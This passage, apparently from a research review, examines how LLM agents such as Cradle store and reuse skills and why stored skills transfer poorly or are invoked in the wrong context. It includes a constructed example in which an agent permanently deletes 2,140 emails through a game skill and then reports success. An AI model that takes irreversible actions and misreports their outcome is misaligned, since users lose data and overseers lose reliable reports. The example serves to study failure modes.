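All of Cradle's environments share the six modules, the backbone model, the embedding model and the low-level keyboard and mouse commands. Most of the rest is specific to one program or a few. For Stardew Valley and Cities: Skylines, the developers drew a grid over the screenshots to help GPT-4o locate things. For Feishu, they wrote a filter to remove the application's on-screen watermarks. For Cities: Skylines, they also put a step-by-step building plan into the prompt, with grid positions that apply only to the map they used.

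The code has the same separation. The public repository, which BAAI-Agents maintains, keeps games and software on two branches, and its 2024 instructions include getting both. Each game or program has its own folder of resources and its own skill registry, which lists the skills the agent can call there.

Cradle seems to keep its skill libraries separate for convenience. Tan and colleagues don't present the separation as a safeguard, and nothing in the skills would stop them from running in the wrong program. If someone loaded a game's library for use in Outlook, `play_card` would still press X, and might type the letter into an email.

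Nobody appears to have tested whether Cradle can use a skill learned in one program in another. The 2024 paper reports no experiment in which Cradle used a skill learned in a game in an application or in a different game. Its appendix on OSWorld describes only the fixed list of basic skills, and the abstract and slides for the ICML version mention no such test. The evidence supports the claim in the summary for general readers that Cradle can "store useful skills for future tasks" only for later tasks in the same program.

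Cradle is good evidence that one agent design can work in very different environments, but it doesn't show whether a shared memory would help or harm such an agent. Transfer from the games can't explain its success in Chrome or its failures in CapCut, because the agent had no game skills available in either program.

Cradle's developers carried some wording from the games into the prompts for desktop applications. One of the printed prompts for CapCut, which asks the model to classify a screenshot, tells it to imagine that it is playing Red Dead Redemption 2. The prompts for Chrome and Meitu refer to a wide range of tasks "in the game". The developers seem to have copied prompts written for a game and missed a few phrases when adapting them. Tan and colleagues don't discuss these phrases, and no one has measured whether they affected the agent's behaviour.

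## Does a skill stored in one environment help in another?

An agent may do well in a new environment because of its backbone model rather than its memory, as Cradle's keyboard shortcut in Chrome illustrates. To find out whether a stored skill helped, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks without that skill.

Several studies from 2026 find that stored skills sometimes help outside the setting in which an agent learned them, and sometimes do harm. The largest gains come from reusing a skill on the task it was written for. None of the studies transfers a skill from a game to office software.

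### Separating memory from what the model already knew

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 180 tasks in six areas of office and programming work, from debugging code to scheduling meetings. Each area has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share a basic procedure, such as checking a table's columns before querying it.

The agent starts with three learning tasks. After each one, a separately called model receives a summary of the attempt and the test results, and can write a skill, revise one or leave the library unchanged. The agent then attempts three harder tasks from the same family. The context-shift task hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, another task offers shortcuts that would pass a superficial check, and the last requires combining the skill with others.

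Three controls help to show where a success came from:

- With no memory, the agent attempts the same tasks without any stored material, which measures what the model can already do.
- With raw trajectories, the agent retrieves condensed records of its earlier attempts instead of skills, which shows whether writing a skill added anything to keeping the record.
- With a frozen library, the agent can read its skills during the harder tasks but cannot change them, so it can't benefit from skills written during the test.

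In one version of the experiment, agents wrote skills after their first attempt and revised them only after later failures. On the context-shift tasks, three of the ten models did better with these skills than with no memory, six did worse and one did the same. Each model attempted only 30 such tasks, so each difference amounts to one or two tasks.

Across all the harder tasks, the average success rate was 34.7% with no memory, about 32% with these skills and 37.6% with raw trajectories. When agents could revise their skills after every learning task, the average was about 35%. The trajectories therefore seem to have contained useful information that the agents lost when turning them into skills.

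Testing a skill library on familiar tasks can be misleading. Lei and colleagues also reran the learning tasks with the finished library, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.9% with the skills it had written, up from 38.9% with no memory. On the harder tasks, the same skills lowered its score from 37.8% to 32.2%.

The area of work affected success much more than the type of memory did. On the harder tasks, average success differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest areas, but by about 5 points between the best and worst memory conditions. Comparing an agent's results in two environments without a control in each could easily make a difference in difficulty look like an effect of memory.

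Lei and colleagues empty the library before each new area, so nothing stored in it can carry over from one area to the next. Their results concern new tasks in a familiar environment, but their controls would suit a study of carry-over.

### New tasks in the same environment

A skill can make an agent perform worse even when the environment stays the same. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues tested six models in five domains. Each model attempted some training tasks, and one of five models condensed the record of those attempts into a skill. The model that had made the attempts then tried new tasks from the same domain with the skill in its prompt.

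This gave 150 combinations, of which 25% showed negative transfer. The rate was 13% for spreadsheets and for software repair, but 47% for ALFWorld, a simulated household and the most game-like of the five domains. All but one of the losses were smaller than five points. Some gains were larger, up to almost 15 points for GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a task a single skill should cover. The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of app, office and data-science tasks, using two agents. One agent works straight through a task and writes one skill from the whole run. The other divides the task into subtasks and writes a skill from each. Each agent ran with skills stored as text notes, with skills stored as Python functions, and with no memory. The table gives the average success rates.

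| Agent | No memory | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task agent | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtask agent | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

The two agents differ even without a memory, so it is fairer to compare results within each row. On average, whole-task skills were worse than no skills, while subtask skills helped a little. Both agents did better with text than with code.

The subtask agent's way of working does not seem to explain the whole difference. When Feng and colleagues gave the subtask agent's skills to the whole-task agent, it did better with them than with its own on all three sets of tasks.

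Results for individual models varied much more. On AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 27.3% to 1.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 68.1% to 52.3%. But with subtask skills, Gemini's rate rose from 68.3% to 72.4% using text and to 77.5% using code, so text skills do better than code skills on average but not for every model.

Skills stored as code can work very well when tasks share a structure. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 tasks built around repeated sequences of tool calls, such as analysing several software repositories in the same way. Agents could save a working sequence as a program and run it on the next item. This cut GPT-5.2's average token use by 79%, while its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Programs saved at one level of difficulty also worked at others, but these tasks are similar,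 because the levels differ mainly in the number of items and the number of steps for each.

Robot experiments also give some support to storing skills as code. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated robot arm in ten tasks, such as putting two cans in a basket and placing a cup in a microwave. After a successful run, the agent saved a skill that combined written advice, code and records of the attempt.

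When Xie and colleagues removed the code and kept the advice, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate fell from 67.5% to 15%. The other three models' rates changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. This experiment compared text with and without code, whereas Feng and colleagues tested text against code. Together, the results suggest that code helps when the agent would otherwise have to work out a difficult procedure again, provided the procedure still fits.

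Xie and colleagues also gave agents a skill from a different task but none from the task at hand. Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44%, while Opus 5's fell from 60% to 56%. Both agents spent less time per task, with Opus 5's average falling from 77 minutes to 43.5. These averages include failed runs, so they don't show that successful runs became faster. Some of the paired tasks were very similar, such as putting two cans in a basket and putting cheese and butter in a basket.

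### A new benchmark and a new role

A skill can also move to a separate benchmark that calls for similar work. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) describe a system that studies an agent's failures, proposes a skill and tests it on separate questions. They ran the system on SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. One resulting skill tells the agent to consider other meanings of the search terms, compare several sources and check that its answer is complete before stopping.

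Alzubi and colleagues then used this skill, unchanged, on 128 questions from BrowseComp, another test of web research. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

The experience on SealQA may also not have been necessary, since a model could write "Keep searching and check several sources" without attempting a single question. *SkillEvolBench* controls for this by having a model write the skill from a description of the task family before any attempt. The comparison on BrowseComp has no such control, so it tests whether the advice helps but not whether the agent had to learn it.

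A change in purpose can matter even when the file type stays the same. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. One of its skills deals with PDF files, which a project manager might need to summarise for executives and a data scientist might need to turn into data.

Belikova and colleagues let one skill develop separately on a project manager's tasks and a data scientist's tasks. It improved results by 11.7 points for the project manager and 6.2 points for the data scientist. When they swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Both versions covered the same subject and file format, so a label such as "for PDF files" would not have prevented the loss.

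This evidence comes from one skill and one pair of roles. Belikova and colleagues also measure many of their results against the handwritten skill that each version started from. If they did so here, the losses mean that the borrowed skill was worse than the original, but not necessarily worse than having no skill.

### A new simulator

The clearest evidence of skills moving between separate environments comes from robotics. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), Zhang, Ge and colleagues let a group of agents practise in the LIBERO-PRO simulator before giving them any tasks. The agents invented their own exercises, preferring unfamiliar ones of medium difficulty, and saved pieces of working code as skills. After 50 rounds, the researchers froze the skill library and gave it to CaP-Agent0, a simpler agent that otherwise has only basic robot functions.

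On new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 23.2% of the time with no learned skills and 32.3% with the library. With a library built from 50 rounds of randomly chosen exercises, it reached only 24.7%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of exercises rather than from having more code to call.

Zhang and colleagues then used the LIBERO-PRO library in RoboSuite, a different simulator that the agents had not seen during practice. Over seven tasks with 50 trials each, CaP-Agent0's success rate rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. It improved on four tasks:

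- lifting a cube, from 34 successes to 42
- restacking cubes, from 17 to 23
- stacking cubes, from 23 to 30
- lifting an object with two arms, from 5 to 17

With or without the library, the agent never assembled a nut and always wiped up a spill. Handing an object from one arm to the other went from 12 successes to 10, a difference that could be chance. The large gain in two-arm lifting is surprising because the agents had practised with a single arm.

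This is good evidence that a frozen library can help in a second environment, though the environments had a lot in common. In both, the agent wrote programs to make a robot move objects. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a random library or raw trajectories in RoboSuite, so it is less clear which part of the stored experience helped there.

They also tried the library on a real robot. Successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80, which is encouraging but could be due to chance. They list as a limitation that skills poorly suited to the new task can hurt performance.

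### A new agent

A skill can also move to another agent in the same environment. This matters when developers replace an agent's backbone model but keep its library, because the new model has to use skills that another model wrote.

Xie and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a model from the company Moonshot, robot skills that four other models had written. Kimi K3 succeeded on its first attempt 12% of the time with no memory and between 42% and 66% of the time with the skills, depending on which model had written them. Its final success rate, after any further attempts, rose from 48% to between 80% and 94%.

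These gains are large, but Kimi K3 received a skill for the same task it was attempting. One in five test runs also used the same starting conditions as the run that produced the skill. The results show that a different model can follow the skills, but provide little evidence about new tasks.

Xie and colleagues found a similar effect on a real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials on its own and in 21 of 30 with skills from GPT-6 Astra. Again, the skills were for the same tasks.

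A skill that helps one model may not help another. Huang and colleagues gave six models a spreadsheet skill based on GPT-5.4's experience, and all six improved, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. A skill based on the experience of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model in the study, helped some models but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

Experience from several models may produce skills that more models can use. In a test by Belikova and colleagues, skills based on the records of several models led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with between 36% and 59.4% for skills based on a single model's records. Records from weaker models were often more useful than those from stronger ones, possibly because they included more mistakes to learn from.

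### A new kind of program

None of these studies moves a skill from a game to desktop software, or from one commercial game to another. Cradle had suitable environments for both tests, but its developers kept the skill libraries separate.

The gap also appears in research on games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that play, design and test games. The game-playing agents it describes carry abilities between games mainly through shared weights, while the memory systems mostly reuse experience within one game. S3Gym, for example, tests whether experience helps in new configurations of the same game. REGENT can play a game it was not trained on, but it does so by retrieving demonstrations of that game.

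The survey describes a study of 120 training configurations in which models learned skills in their weights. The models first learned to operate the controls, which helped them in many game worlds. What they learned later helped only in the worlds they had trained on and in similar ones. If skill libraries behave the same way, skills for handling menus and windows should transfer to more environments than skills that depend on a game's rules or map. This is only a guess, because a model can blend what it has learned in its weights, whereas an agent with a library retrieves separate entries.

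In the memory experiments described in this section, agents wrote code, called tools or issued text commands. None used a screen, keyboard and mouse, so the experiments also leave open whether stored skills would help agents that do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold in environments with images.

It is therefore unknown whether a skill from a game would help an agent in an office application, harm it or make no difference. Based on the robot results, a skill could plausibly help when the two environments need similar actions, but the PDF results make it plausible that a skill could do harm when the environments look similar and the work has a different purpose. Both conditions may hold between games and office software, which share menus, buttons and dialog boxes but use them for different purposes.

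### Why small skills travel better

A skill that covers a whole task is useful only if most of that task comes up again. Suppose an agent has learned to find an electricity bill in its user's email, pay it, look up each flatmate's phone number and send them a request for their share. The whole procedure would help little with arranging a dinner, but the step that looks up phone numbers could be reused.

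Feng and colleagues turn this idea into a score that can be computed from only the skills and the task descriptions. They calculate the cosine similarity c_j between the embeddings of a skill s and each task j, then derive two measures from these similarities.

Specificity is a measure of how closely the skill matches at least one task. It is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, t_i and t_k, are to each other:

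specificity(s) = Pr[max_j c_j ≥ cos(t_i, t_k)]

Abstractness is a measure of how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over all N tasks:

abstractness(s) = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N

The softmax function converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the most similar tasks. H is the entropy of these shares, which is higher when they are more even. The exponential of H is the effective number of tasks to which the skill is relevant, and dividing it by N gives a proportion. The utility of a skill is its specificity multiplied by its abstractness.

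In an invented example, the six pairs among four tasks have similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Three skills would then score as follows, rounded to one decimal place.

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill and collect each flatmate's share | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Look up a contact's phone number | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
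| Work carefully | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The phone number skill does best because it is fairly close to all four tasks. The bill skill matches one task very well but is almost irrelevant to the others, and "Work carefully" is equally relevant to every task but not close to any of them.

In the experiments, subtask skills had higher utility than whole-task skills in almost every comparison, and text skills had higher utility than code skills. When Feng and colleagues ranked each agent's tasks by the average utility of the skills it retrieved, the subtask agent's success rate rose from 22.8% in the lowest group to 31% in the highest, and the whole-task agent's rose from 14% to 24.5%. Neither specificity nor abstractness alone predicted the subtask agent's success.

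This correlation could have another cause. For example, common types of task may be easier and may also have more skills that resemble them. Feng and colleagues therefore split each library into a high-utility half and a low-utility half, and reran the agent on the same tasks with each half separately. The agent did better with the high-utility half, which is stronger evidence that the skills affected its performance.

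"Abstract" here means relevant to many tasks, not vague. Huang and colleagues found that the more useful skills described a specific type of failure and what to do about it. One successful spreadsheet skill, for instance, was to calculate values in advance when the program would not evaluate its formulas. A less useful skill gave general advice to understand the requirements before writing code.

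Useful skills are also hard to recognise by reading them. When GPT-5.4 compared pairs of skills, it picked the more useful one only 46.4% of the time, which is about chance level. When the skills differed in usefulness by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it tended to prefer the worse skill.

Huang and colleagues then told the skill-writing models to describe how failures happen, give specific actions and list risky actions to avoid. This improved the skills in all nine combinations they tested, by an average of 1.55 points. Asking instead for more conventional qualities, including clarity, conciseness and generality, made the skills worse by an average of 0.59 points. The best skills to carry between tasks may therefore be narrow and concrete, with steps that many tasks share.

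This is still in tension with the results from Lei and colleagues, whose agents did better with raw trajectories than with skills. That may be because a raw trajectory lets the model decide which details matter after it has seen the new task, whereas a skill fixes that choice when the agent has seen only the old tasks. Small skills may reduce this problem because each one involves fewer such choices.

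Utility is also a limited guide to whether a skill will carry over, because it depends on how similar the skill's description is to the tasks, and a description can match a task even when the skill's assumptions do not hold. For example, the pop-up skill from the farming game is small and concrete, and would probably score well across a mixture of games and office software, although it is wrong for the mail program.

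## How does a stored skill come to be used in the wrong place?

The pop-up skill from the farming game is wrong for the mail program because it depends on pop-ups being harmless, which is true only in the game. Wrong-context invocation is the use of a stored item where the conditions it depends on do not hold.

Cradle shortlists the K stored skills most similar to the current task, and its backbone model picks from the shortlist. This can go wrong in three ways:

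- In a retrieval fault, the shortlist leaves out the skill the agent needs and contains unsuitable ones.
- In a selection fault, the right skill is on the shortlist but the backbone model picks another.
- In an assumption fault, the chosen skill suits the task as worded, but it depends on something that is not true of the current situation.

A better embedding model or a longer shortlist can reduce retrieval faults, and clearer descriptions can reduce selection faults. These changes do little to prevent assumption faults, because the skill's description may be accurate for the game or application where the agent learned it.

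Many newer agents have no separate retrieval step. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes the design behind Anthropic's Agent Skills, in which the prompt lists the name and a short description of every skill. The model opens a skill's full text only if it judges the skill relevant. It therefore retrieves and selects a skill in one decision, before reading any conditions in the full text.

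### One key, three actions

An assumption fault can occur within a single environment. Early in Red Dead Redemption 2, the agent has to hitch its horse to a post by holding the E key near it. Tan and colleagues point out that pressing E is also the only step in dismounting and in opening a door, so the stored programs for these three actions could be almost identical apart from their names.

Suppose the agent calls its hitching skill while the horse is still too far from the post. Retrieval and selection have both worked, because this is the right skill for the task, but the character may get off the horse instead of hitching it. Tan and colleagues warn that an unintended dismount can mislead the agent about what its action did and disrupt its later plans. GPT-4o might even misdiagnose the skill as faulty and rewrite code that was correct.

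The game has other cases like this. A skill for picking up an object can fail because the character is too far away or has a full bag. Tapping the left Alt key has a different effect from holding it down. In each case, the skill's name describes a result, but its code only presses a key, and the effect depends on the state of the game.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often something similar happens in programming and office tasks. It compared 528 matched sets of runs with and without a skill, and used a language model to label the main reason for each success or failure. The model labelled 10.0% of the runs with a skill as misapplied or ignored guidance. It gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs that had no stored material, which gives some idea of the labelling error.

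In many of these failures, the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. The label also covers agents that ignored a skill, so assumption faults alone probably account for less than 10%. The skills prevented other mistakes, such as software setup errors, and overall success was slightly higher with them (61.9%) than without them (59.1%).

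A skill can also carry an assumption about when the work is finished. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that stopped after its skill's last step, which was to commit and document the changes. Without the skill, the same agent went on to a validation step that the task's tests depended on. This was a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

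### A constructed example: a pawn-shop skill in a mail program

The following example is invented, since Cradle keeps its skill libraries separate. In Dealer's Life 2, the skill `process_dialog` clicks the first option in a dialog to keep the game moving. The agent has separate skills, `accept_deal` and `reject_deal`, for when the choice matters, as in closing a deal.

Suppose someone merges this library with Cradle's desktop skills and asks the agent to empty the Junk folder in Outlook, which was one of Cradle's test tasks. The agent clicks the Archive folder by mistake and then the command to delete everything. A dialog appears to confirm the permanent deletion of all 2,140 messages, with Delete as the first button and Cancel as the second.

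1. In task inference, GPT-4o describes the next step as "respond to the dialog so that the task can go on". This leaves out both the deletion and the name of the folder.
2. In retrieval, the embedding model compares this sentence with the stored skills and produces the invented scores below. With K set to 3, the first three skills go to GPT-4o.
3. In action planning, GPT-4o picks `process_dialog`, whose description is closest to the wording of the step. The description mentions a game, which is a clue that the skill belongs elsewhere, but GPT-4o misses it.
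4. In execution, the skill clicks Delete.
5. In self-reflection, GPT-4o sees that the dialog has closed and the folder is empty, and reports success. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did sometimes mistake a closed dialog for a completed task.

| Skill | Written for | Similarity | What it would do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| `process_dialog` | Dealer's Life 2 | 0.84 | Click the first option, Delete |
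| `reject_deal` | Dealer's Life 2 | 0.71 | Try to click a cross |
| Click a chosen element | Desktop software | 0.66 | Click whichever button GPT-4o names |
| `press_key` | Desktop software | 0.48 | Press whichever key GPT-4o names |

The general clicking skill could have cancelled the deletion. It was on the shortlist, so the failure to use it is a selection fault. If K had been 2, the shortlist would have left that skill out and GPT-4o could not have chosen it, which would have been a retrieval fault. Both cases also involve an assumption fault, because `process_dialog` is safe only where the first option is harmless.

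If the agent had opened the Junk folder as intended, the same click would have completed the task and given the agent more reason to use `process_dialog` on the next deletion dialog.

The example assumes that the skill finds the first button wherever it is. Buttons in Dealer's Life 2 have fixed positions, so the real skill may click a fixed point on the screen, and that click could miss the dialog.

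### Skill shadowing

The more skills a library holds, the more likely one of them is to sound right for a task it doesn't suit. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, call the resulting loss "skill shadowing", after the way a variable in a program can hide another with the same name.

Researchers used SkillsBench, a set of office, data and scientific tasks that come with skills written for them. They kept only the task and model combinations in which the skills clearly helped, and compared a library of just those skills with larger libraries. The average pass rate fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills in the library, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202.

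In one task, the agent had to count coins in a video of a Mario game. The task's own skills covered video processing, image editing and counting objects. But the large library also contained `video-frame-extraction`, a skill from other tasks whose description sounded closer to the request, and the agent used it in all 26 runs. Extracting frames is a sensible way to start counting coins in a video, but this skill was not one of those known to help with the task.

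The exact count is uncertain. An appendix table gives 51 runs for the same pair of skills, and its rows add up to more wrong choices than the overall results allow.

To find out why the pass rate fell, Song and Wei sorted the runs by whether the agent used only helpful skills, at least one other skill, or no skill at all. The overall pass rate is then

p = π_helpful ρ_helpful + π_other ρ_other + π_none ρ_none

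where π is the share of runs in each group and ρ is the pass rate within the group. With only helpful skills in the library, this comes to 0.88 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.47. With 202 skills, it is 0.53 × 0.45 + 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.07 ≈ 0.27.

If only the pass rates within the groups had changed, the result would have been 0.88 × 0.45 + 0.12 × 0.07 ≈ 0.40. About 7 points of the fall therefore come from worse performance within each group, perhaps because of the longer prompt. The other 13 or so come from the agent's choices about which skills to use. Song and Wei call this part of the fall shadowing, and their own estimate is 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 26.

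Shadowing in this sense also includes runs in which the agent used no skill, and these runs account for most of the change. The two models behaved very differently, as the table shows for the smallest and largest libraries.

| Model and library | Only helpful skills used | At least one other skill used | No skill used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, helpful skills only | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
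| Sonnet 4.6, helpful skills only | 97.5% | – | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped using skills, and its pass rate fell by 26 points. Sonnet kept using them but chose wrong ones more often, and its pass rate fell by 15 points. Song and Wei attribute only about 4 of Sonnet's 15 points to shadowing, an effect too small to distinguish from zero with this much data. The Mario task is a clear case of a selection fault, but most of the drop in pass rates in this study came from skills that the agent never used.

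### Missed skills and wrong skills

Other studies find that agents with large libraries fail to open the right skill more often than they open a wrong one. Liu, Chen and Zhang gave three open-weight models the right skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks, then added as many as 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of the right skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. With 1,000 extra skills, agents opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs.

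The models still picked 73.9% of the right skills from the same large library when Liu, Chen and Zhang asked them only to choose skills, not to do the task. During the task itself, the agents seem to have lost track of the skills while also reading files and planning commands.

Agents missed the right skills mainly because of the content of the other entries, rather than the length of the list. On ten of the tasks, agents opened 18.6% of the right skills when the list held 1,000 real but irrelevant entries. When the researchers replaced those entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, the figure rose to 63.9%.

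Choosing skills in a separate step before starting the task helps. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, one of the models, GLM-5, solved 42.7% of tasks within three attempts when it chose skills as it worked, and 58.5% when it first picked up to five skills and then saw only those. But the agent may later need a skill it didn't pick and can no longer use. A separate step also wouldn't prevent an assumption fault, because the model would still be choosing from descriptions.

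Jiang and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They gave agents the right skills for a SkillsBench task, mixed with a varying number of others, and recorded which skills the agents accessed. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of accessed skills that were right fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success barely changed (36.4% to 39.3%).

Those agents were probably browsing. In the pool of 100, they still accessed more than half of the right skills. SkillsBench tasks have about 2.5 right skills on average, so the 3.3% figure suggests that agents looked at dozens of skills in a typical run. The skills were files agents could inspect, and opening one that turned out to be useless took little effort.

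Cradle's skills, by contrast, are programs that act on the screen. An agent can read a written skill and decide not to follow it, but calling `process_dialog` performs the click. The stable success rate in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that choosing the wrong skill would be harmless for an agent using a library like Cradle's.

Similar skills cause more errors than a large number of unrelated ones. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues had an embedding model rank the skills for each task. In a pool of 100, it put a right skill first 93.2% of the time when the others were dissimilar, but only 53.4% when they were similar. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) added one similar competitor for each skill, such as a skill for averages next to one for sums. This reduced the accuracy of skill selection by 7% to 30%.

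In an ordinary library, adding skills still makes a wrong choice more likely, partly because more skills usually means more overlap between them. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), reports a controlled test in which a model chose correctly about 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

In a library shared by games and desktop software, many skill descriptions would probably overlap, because an agent that works through the screen would describe its skills using the menus and dialogs found in both. None of these experiments mixed game skills with office skills, but their results suggest that choosing the right skill from a mixed library would be harder than expected from its size alone.

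### Searching 34,000 real skills

In the benchmarks above, the library always contains a suitable skill, often one written for the specific task, but a real library may not. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
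|---|---|---|---|
| Must load the task's own skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Has the task's own skills, may load them | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the agent had to load the skills, so comparing them shows the effect of letting the agent choose. With that choice, Claude lost about 4 points and Qwen almost 10, while Kimi's result hardly changed.

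The third row adds retrieval. A single search by embedding similarity, much like Cradle's, put 47.0% of the right skills among its top five results. When Claude could rewrite its queries and inspect the results before choosing five skills, it found 65.5%. Even the better method missed about a third of the right skills, so retrieval errors were common in a library of this size.

In the fourth row, no skill in the collection was written for the task, so the agent had to use the closest ones available. This condition is the most like using a skill from another environment, although the skills still came from software work. Most of the benefit was gone by this row, and two of the three models did slightly worse than with no skills.

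### Do stronger models notice the misfit?

Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. If they are right, using skills in the wrong context may become less of a problem as models improve.

Their results give this some support. Claude loaded at least one skill in 62% of runs when it had the task's own skills, but in only 16% when it had to search a collection that lacked them. Kimi's rate fell from 86% to 38% and Qwen's from 74% to 55%, so Claude was the most selective. Claude was also the only model that still scored higher than it did with no skills, but all three models were within 3 points of their no-skill scores, and differences that small could be chance. Each model also ran in a different agent program and did its own searching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model strength.

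A low rate of use also doesn't show that a model has detected that a skill doesn't fit the task. Even when the right skills were available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. In the experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of right skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate on a smaller set of tasks fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Claude could evidently do much of the work without the skills, and it skipped suitable skills as well as unsuitable ones.

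*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models left a skill alone on 53 tasks written to share its topic without needing its procedure. The models that were best at following skills on suitable tasks tended to be worse at leaving unneeded ones alone. Most of the unnecessary uses came from requests for a document on the skill's topic. Six models are limited evidence, but this is the most direct test of the question, and it counts against the idea that generally more capable models are better at leaving unneeded skills alone.

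Song and Wei's results fit this, since Sonnet picked wrong skills more often than the smaller Haiku did. The results of *SkillCoach* (2026) also fit. Skills raised the accuracy of Opus 4.7 from 18% to 88% and that of GPT-5.5 from 24% to 80%, but finding the right skill became unreliable when the library contained plausible alternatives. A model that gains so much from skills has good reason to use them, which may make it less inclined to question one that looks relevant.

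Stronger models probably help when the screen shows that a skill doesn't fit. In the Outlook example, a current model would be much more likely than GPT-4o to read "delete permanently" and stop. But when nothing on the screen reveals an assumption, the agent needs information from the stored entry or another source.

A skill can also affect an agent that never opens it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes a task about average customs duties for 1939 to 1941, where the correct answer was about 37.7%. The agent got it right with no skills installed. With each of three different skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it opened no skills in any of those runs. The only addition to its prompt was the list of skill descriptions. This is only one task, but the same wrong answer with three libraries is unlikely to be a coincidence.

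## Can reflections carry a game's norms as well as its techniques?

A reflection, like the skill descriptions in the customs-duties task, affects an agent only as text in its prompt. That text can contain a technique, such as how to close a pop-up, or a norm, such as the view that pop-ups never matter. There is good evidence that stored experience can change an agent's conduct as well as its competence, but nobody appears to have tested whether a norm from a game affects what an agent does in a real application.

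### Why advice travels more easily than code

Stored code often fails in a program it wasn't written for, and that failure may prevent a harmful action. A reflection such as "don't let warnings slow you down" names no keys or buttons, so it can't fail in this way. The backbone model works out how to follow the reflection in whatever program is open, and the agent can do so competently even when the advice is bad.

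*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of storing experience on six coding benchmarks. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve only memories from the other five. The table gives the average success rate for GPT-5-mini, with three attempts per task.

| What the agent retrieved | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Commands and their results | 53.4% |
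| A workflow of reusable actions | 53.8% |
| A summary that analyses why the attempt worked or failed | 54.6% |
| A general insight | 56.0% |

The differences are small, but their order fits the idea that general advice transfers best. The records of commands lowered success on two of the six benchmarks, while the insights lowered it on none. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to working habits, such as checking a result carefully, rather than to code for particular tasks. Checking one's work is harmless, but it is close to a norm.

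This seems to contradict Lei and colleagues, whose agents did better with raw trajectories than with written skills. But their new tasks came from the same family as the old ones, so the details in a trajectory were more likely to be relevant.

Kim and colleagues told the model not to mention specific files or details, so that its insights would be general. The same instruction could remove a game's name from a reflection, and the name is the clearest sign of where the lesson applies.

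An agent may apply a reflection where it doesn't fit, even if the reflection keeps the details. In *BenchTrace* (2026), overly specific reflections didn't help in other task contexts, and agents sometimes applied them so rigidly that the reflections hindered them.

### Where stored self-criticism came from

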